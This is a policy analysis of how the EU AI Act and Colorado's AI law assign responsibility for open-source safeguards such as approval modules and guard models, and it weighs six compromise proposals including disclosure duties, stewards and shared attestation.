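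The employer also can't rely on the recruiter's click before the rejection, because somebody has to consider the case again if the applicant asks for a review. The statute doesn't require a different person, but a recruiter who has already rejected the applicant may find it hard to start afresh. The October draft would also let the applicant see her final rank or score. Crenshaw opposes this because it could harm companies competitively and make fraud easier, particularly if somebody used a score to work out how the model works.

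Some programs that need no compliance work under the AI Act will need some in Colorado. A simple program that uses human-written rules to reject everyone without a particular certificate generally isn't AI under the European law. Colorado's definition covers computation of any kind, with exceptions such as calculators and certain spreadsheets. The Chamber of Commerce has asked the state to confirm that the law doesn't cover fixed cut-offs, so a company that sells such a program should check the final rules before January.

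## Should open-source developers carry more of the responsibility?

Volunteers like the two people behind the approval module probably shouldn't carry more of the responsibility. They can't see how anyone uses their code, they earn nothing from it, and a legal duty might lead them to stop publishing it. But there is a good case for making large companies that give away guard models disclose the faults they know about. There is little evidence on how regulation affects open-source safeguards or how often these safeguards cause harm, so both sides of the debate rely more on argument than on measurement.

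### The case for leaving the duties with the integrator

The vendor in the CV-ranking example decided to rank job applicants, chose the approval module and its settings, and earns the revenue. It can also test the finished program, which the module's maintainers have never seen. If a rejection goes out without approval because of how the vendor connected two packages, the maintainers could not have found the fault.

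The software developer Bert Hubert argued in berthub.eu's *EU CRA and the Open Source Ecosystem* that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act should work through the companies that make money from open-source software. He wrote it while the EU was still negotiating the Act, and some drafts would have regulated certain open-source projects and foundations directly. Hubert objected that many projects are informal, have no budget and are scattered around the world. Making every developer hire a compliance department, he wrote, "would be the end of the concept". He argued that manufacturers already deal with product rules and can afford more of them. He later added that the final compromise seemed to have addressed most of his concerns.

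The same argument applies to the AI Act. Writing for Linux Foundation Europe, Osborne notes that the Act's high-risk duties go "significantly beyond typical practices of open source developers". It is unreasonable to expect a volunteer who fixes bugs in the evening to run a quality management system. Osborne describes the exemptions as "not blank cheques", though, and doesn't ask for complete immunity.

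Giving open-source developers more responsibility could also reduce the supply of safeguards. In a paper for CERRE, Schnurr warns that suppliers may withhold their products from providers of high-risk systems if they find the duty to share information uncertain or excessive. He expects the losses to be especially harmful in fields such as medicine, where AI could do a lot of good. Withholding safeguards could make products less safe. If the volunteers took down their approval module, the vendor might write its own, which fewer people would have tested, or sell the program without one where the law allowed it.

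### The case for giving developers more responsibility

A vendor can test an approval module or a guard model, but it may not know what to test for. The maintainer has read the bug reports and knows which cases caused problems before. Reed and colleagues point out that the companies that adapt AI models are often smaller and less technically capable than those that developed them. They would keep the main responsibility with the regulated company that uses the AI, but let others share it according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Microsoft funded this research, although its conclusion would do little to reduce the responsibility of companies like Microsoft.

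*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, by Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), is the best-known academic version of the argument. They say a company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but often nobody further away. They call this limit the "accountability horizon". As a result, neither the supplier nor the customer can assess the risks properly. They criticised the original proposal for the AI Act because a customer that repurposed an AI service could become responsible for how somebody else had trained and tested it. They argued that the customer couldn't comply but might pretend that it could.

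The final Act partly answers this criticism by requiring suppliers to share information, but Article 25(4) exempts most open-source components from that duty. The criticism also applies less well to open source because Cobbe and colleagues were mainly writing about AI services that the supplier runs on its own servers and can change or withdraw at any time, whereas a vendor that downloads an approval module keeps its own copy.

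In the 1990s, critics complained that software companies demanded property rights over their products while denying responsibility for them. Open-source volunteers deny responsibility too, but they have given away most of their control over the software, so it is hard to hold them responsible on the grounds of control. It is easier to argue that a guard model's developer should share what it knows, because the vendor can't tell from the weights which examples the developer used for training.

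#### How developers see their own responsibility

Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI, including seven contributors to open-source projects, for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. Many acknowledged that their systems could cause harm but thought preventing it was somebody else's job. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer had used it to make gun barrels. Another, who had published an open-source translation demo, placed the final responsibility with the client that would deploy the service. He also didn't take full responsibility for the software framework he had built on.

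The sample is too small to show how common these attitudes are, and the interviews took place before the AI Act became law. But one interview provides a good counterexample to the idea that developers can't influence what others do. The participant's team had removed parts of a toolkit that would have made it easy to turn face detection (is this a face?) into facial recognition (whose face is it?). Other people could still build a recognition system, but it would take more work.

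Maintainers of safeguards have the same kind of influence through their default settings. LangChain's approval module, for example, pauses only for tools the integrator has listed. If it paused for every tool except those the integrator had exempted, an integrator who forgot to list a dangerous tool would still be protected. Some integrators would find this annoying and switch it off, but the maintainer would have to make the change only once for all of them.

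#### When everybody can blame somebody else

Later research is similarly pessimistic about accountability. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each company can plausibly blame another part of the supply chain. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists nine conditions under which it considers accountability for AI impossible, including gaps between organisations. On Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, a review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper agrees that often no single organisation can legitimately be held accountable.

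These works explain how nobody ends up being held responsible, but it doesn't follow that the maintainer should be. The EU's rule also solves this problem by making one company responsible in advance for the whole product. This may sometimes be unfair to that company, but an injured person knows whom to sue.

The stronger objection is that releasing software as open source can relieve a large company of duties it could easily fulfil. The exemption in Article 25(4) depends on the licence and the type of component, not on the developer's size. A company with thousands of engineers can therefore benefit as much as two volunteers, even if it gives its safeguard away to attract customers for its other products.

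Rules written with small developers in mind can have the same effect. According to Osborne, open-source advocates helped change a 2025 draft of the code of practice for general-purpose models, so that developers no longer needed an acceptable use policy and could answer "none exists". This spares a small project some paperwork, but a large developer could give the same answer, leaving an integrator without a statement of what the model shouldn't be used for.

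### What the evidence shows

#### Money and closures

Many maintainers plausibly couldn't take on new duties, but good evidence about safeguards in particular is hard to find. *Accountability in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2026), a workshop report, still leaves open how to reduce maintainers' workload and make maintenance a career. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) catalogues 28 open-source tools that test whether AI models keep working under difficult conditions. It reports no known earlier systematic study of how well such tools are maintained.

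The fear that regulation will drive projects away is mostly a prediction. Hubert wrote that the draft Cyber Resilience Act would "certainly damage" open-source innovation in Europe, but he gave no example of a project that had closed or restricted access. The final Act differed from the drafts he criticised, so its effects can't show whether he was right about them. Schnurr likewise describes the withdrawal of products as a possibility. A lawmaker could still reasonably take the risk seriously.

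#### Who publishes the safeguards

The picture of the open-source developer as a lone volunteer fits the approval module in the example better than it fits guard models. Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Mistral and Alibaba have released guard models whose weights anyone can download. LangChain and Microsoft publish tools for overseeing agents.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a November 2024 meeting in San Francisco on openness and AI safety, includes an inventory of such safeguards. It lists their licences, size and features, but not which ones companies use most. The inventory shows how loosely people use the word "open". For example, it includes an NVIDIA guard model whose weights are available under the Llama licence, and custom licences like this one may not meet the EU's definition of open source. Stricter rules for companies would therefore affect many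 of the prominent guard models, but perhaps not most of the small packages around them.

#### The study of 1,901 incidents

In a large study from November 2026, *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents and compared 1,901 of them with what the companies involved had told US investors about their risks. In half of these cases, the company had disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next report. The study was not designed to show how often a supplier's component causes harm.

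In their main analysis, Allmendinger and colleagues linked each incident only to the companies that provided or deployed the complete AI system. They then repeated the analysis including suppliers further up the chain, such as the developer of a general-purpose model used in another company's product. This added 53 incidents, most of them through Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA. The share with undisclosed risks rose only from 50.0% to 50.1%.

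The 53 incidents are the extra cases that the researchers could include once they counted suppliers, and they make up 2.7% of the new total of 1,954. That percentage doesn't measure how much of the harm components caused, because some of the original 1,901 incidents may also have involved a faulty component. Most failures of small safeguards would be missing from the data anyway, since volunteers don't file reports for investors and journalists rarely learn which package failed.

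Companies had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents involving systems they provided, but in only 24% of those involving systems they merely deployed. This fits the view that suppliers know more about what can go wrong. But Allmendinger and colleagues suggest the gap may instead arise because deployers cover AI under general warnings about defective products.

Better maps of the supply chain would help. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to identify about 9,700 organisations and the links between them. They consider such mapping necessary for improving accountability. However, they started with 36 large model developers and mapped organisations rather than individuals, so two volunteers without a company wouldn't appear.

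### Six possible compromises

Lawmakers could find a compromise between exempting every open-source developer and treating them all as manufacturers. The table compares six such compromises, some of which already exist in other laws. The costs are rough judgements, not published estimates.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Likely cost | Failure it could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A steward role in AI law | Foundations and companies that support a project | Moderate, mostly for staff who handle reports | Nobody deals with a reported fault |
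| Voluntary attestation | Integrators or a project's sponsors | High for each test, but low if many companies share it | The safeguard doesn't work as described |
| Mandatory disclosure of known limits | The publisher | Low if it already tracks faults | An integrator uses the safeguard where its maker knows it fails |
| Duties only for commercial publishers | Companies that publish safeguards as part of their business | Depends on the duties | A company withholds information that integrators need |
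| Liability for compliance claims | Publishers that make false or unsupported claims | Very low for honest publishers | An integrator relies on a false promise |
| Paid maintenance | Integrators | Moderate, but low if many companies share it | Faults remain because nobody has time to repair them |

None of these measures would stop an employer from switching off the hold on rejections, or a recruiter from approving 500 of them an hour. None, except perhaps liability for false claims, would do much to compensate the rejected applicant.

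#### Disclosure by commercial publishers

The most useful change would probably combine two of the proposals by requiring companies that publish safeguards commercially to disclose known limits. Article 25(2) already requires something similar from the original provider of a system that a customer has turned into a high-risk one. Lawmakers could extend this requirement to components and use the Cyber Resilience Act's distinction between commercial and non-commercial software to keep volunteers exempt.

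The duty would have to require specific information. Allmendinger and colleagues checked a sample of cases in which a company had disclosed the type of risk before the incident, and in almost half of them the warning was only general. Microsoft, for instance, had told investors that "AI algorithms may be flawed". A guard model's developer could satisfy a vague duty with an equally useless sentence. A better rule would require the developer to report which languages and types of harm it tested, the results, and any unrepaired faults. The developer should also have to list what it didn't test. Otherwise it could avoid reporting poor results in German, for example, by not testing in that language.

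Widder and Nafus suggest that each company along the chain could add its own findings to a model card. The vendor could then record, for the next company, that its filter missed 11% of discriminatory explanations. The idea is sensible, but some of the teams they interviewed had treated such documents as low-status paperwork and left them to contractors. A vendor may also not want competitors to read about its product's weaknesses.

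Warning users also presents a practical problem. One interviewee preferred to require an e-mail address for downloads, because this let the company contact its users. In the EU, a developer that does this could lose its open-source exemption if it uses the addresses to warn of faults that aren't security flaws. A voluntary mailing list would avoid the problem, or lawmakers could let developers require addresses for such warnings.

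Companies might respond to new duties by withdrawing their guard models or handing them to a foundation. This risk seems acceptable if the duty is mainly to write down what the company already knows. It would be much greater if the company had to guarantee that the guard worked in every product.

#### Liability for what the developer promises

A rule against false compliance claims would burden developers even less, since they can avoid liability by deleting the words "AI Act compliant". It could also apply to volunteers without giving them extra work. US consumer protection law already works roughly this way for companies. The rule would make it harder for a vendor to believe that installing an approval module was enough, though it wouldn't repair a faulty one.

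#### Stewards and attestations

Copying the steward role into AI law would help most with projects like the bias-testing library, which a foundation supports. The law could require the foundation to have a procedure for handling faults that make the library give wrong results, as well as security flaws. The change would not help with the approval module, because its maintainers have no organisation.

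The definition of a steward would need care. Hubert criticised a draft of the Cyber Resilience Act that partly exempted software only if no single person controlled its development. He wondered whether he could escape the rules by letting a friend make changes to his code. Using the definition in the final Act would at least avoid repeating that argument.

Attestations would save companies from all doing the same test. Suppose 300 companies use the approval module, and each would spend €1,000 checking that it never releases a rejected action. Together they would spend €300,000, whereas a shared test for €20,000 would cost each of them about €67. Each company would still have to test its own settings. They would also have to trust the tester, and the accusations against the certification company Delve suggest that this can be difficult.

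#### Paying the people who maintain the code

Hubert pointed out that manufacturers of physical products always pay for their components. He proposed that companies using open-source software should form coalitions to fund audits and improvements, and that taking part should count towards the checks the law requires of them.

If maintaining the approval module cost €60,000 a year, the 300 companies could cover it by paying €200 each. But if only ten paid, they would have to contribute €6,000 each, while the other 290 got the same repairs for free. Hubert's proposal gives companies a reason to pay, because contributors would get something that the others don't. For a high-risk AI system, a contribution should count only towards checking the component, not the finished product.
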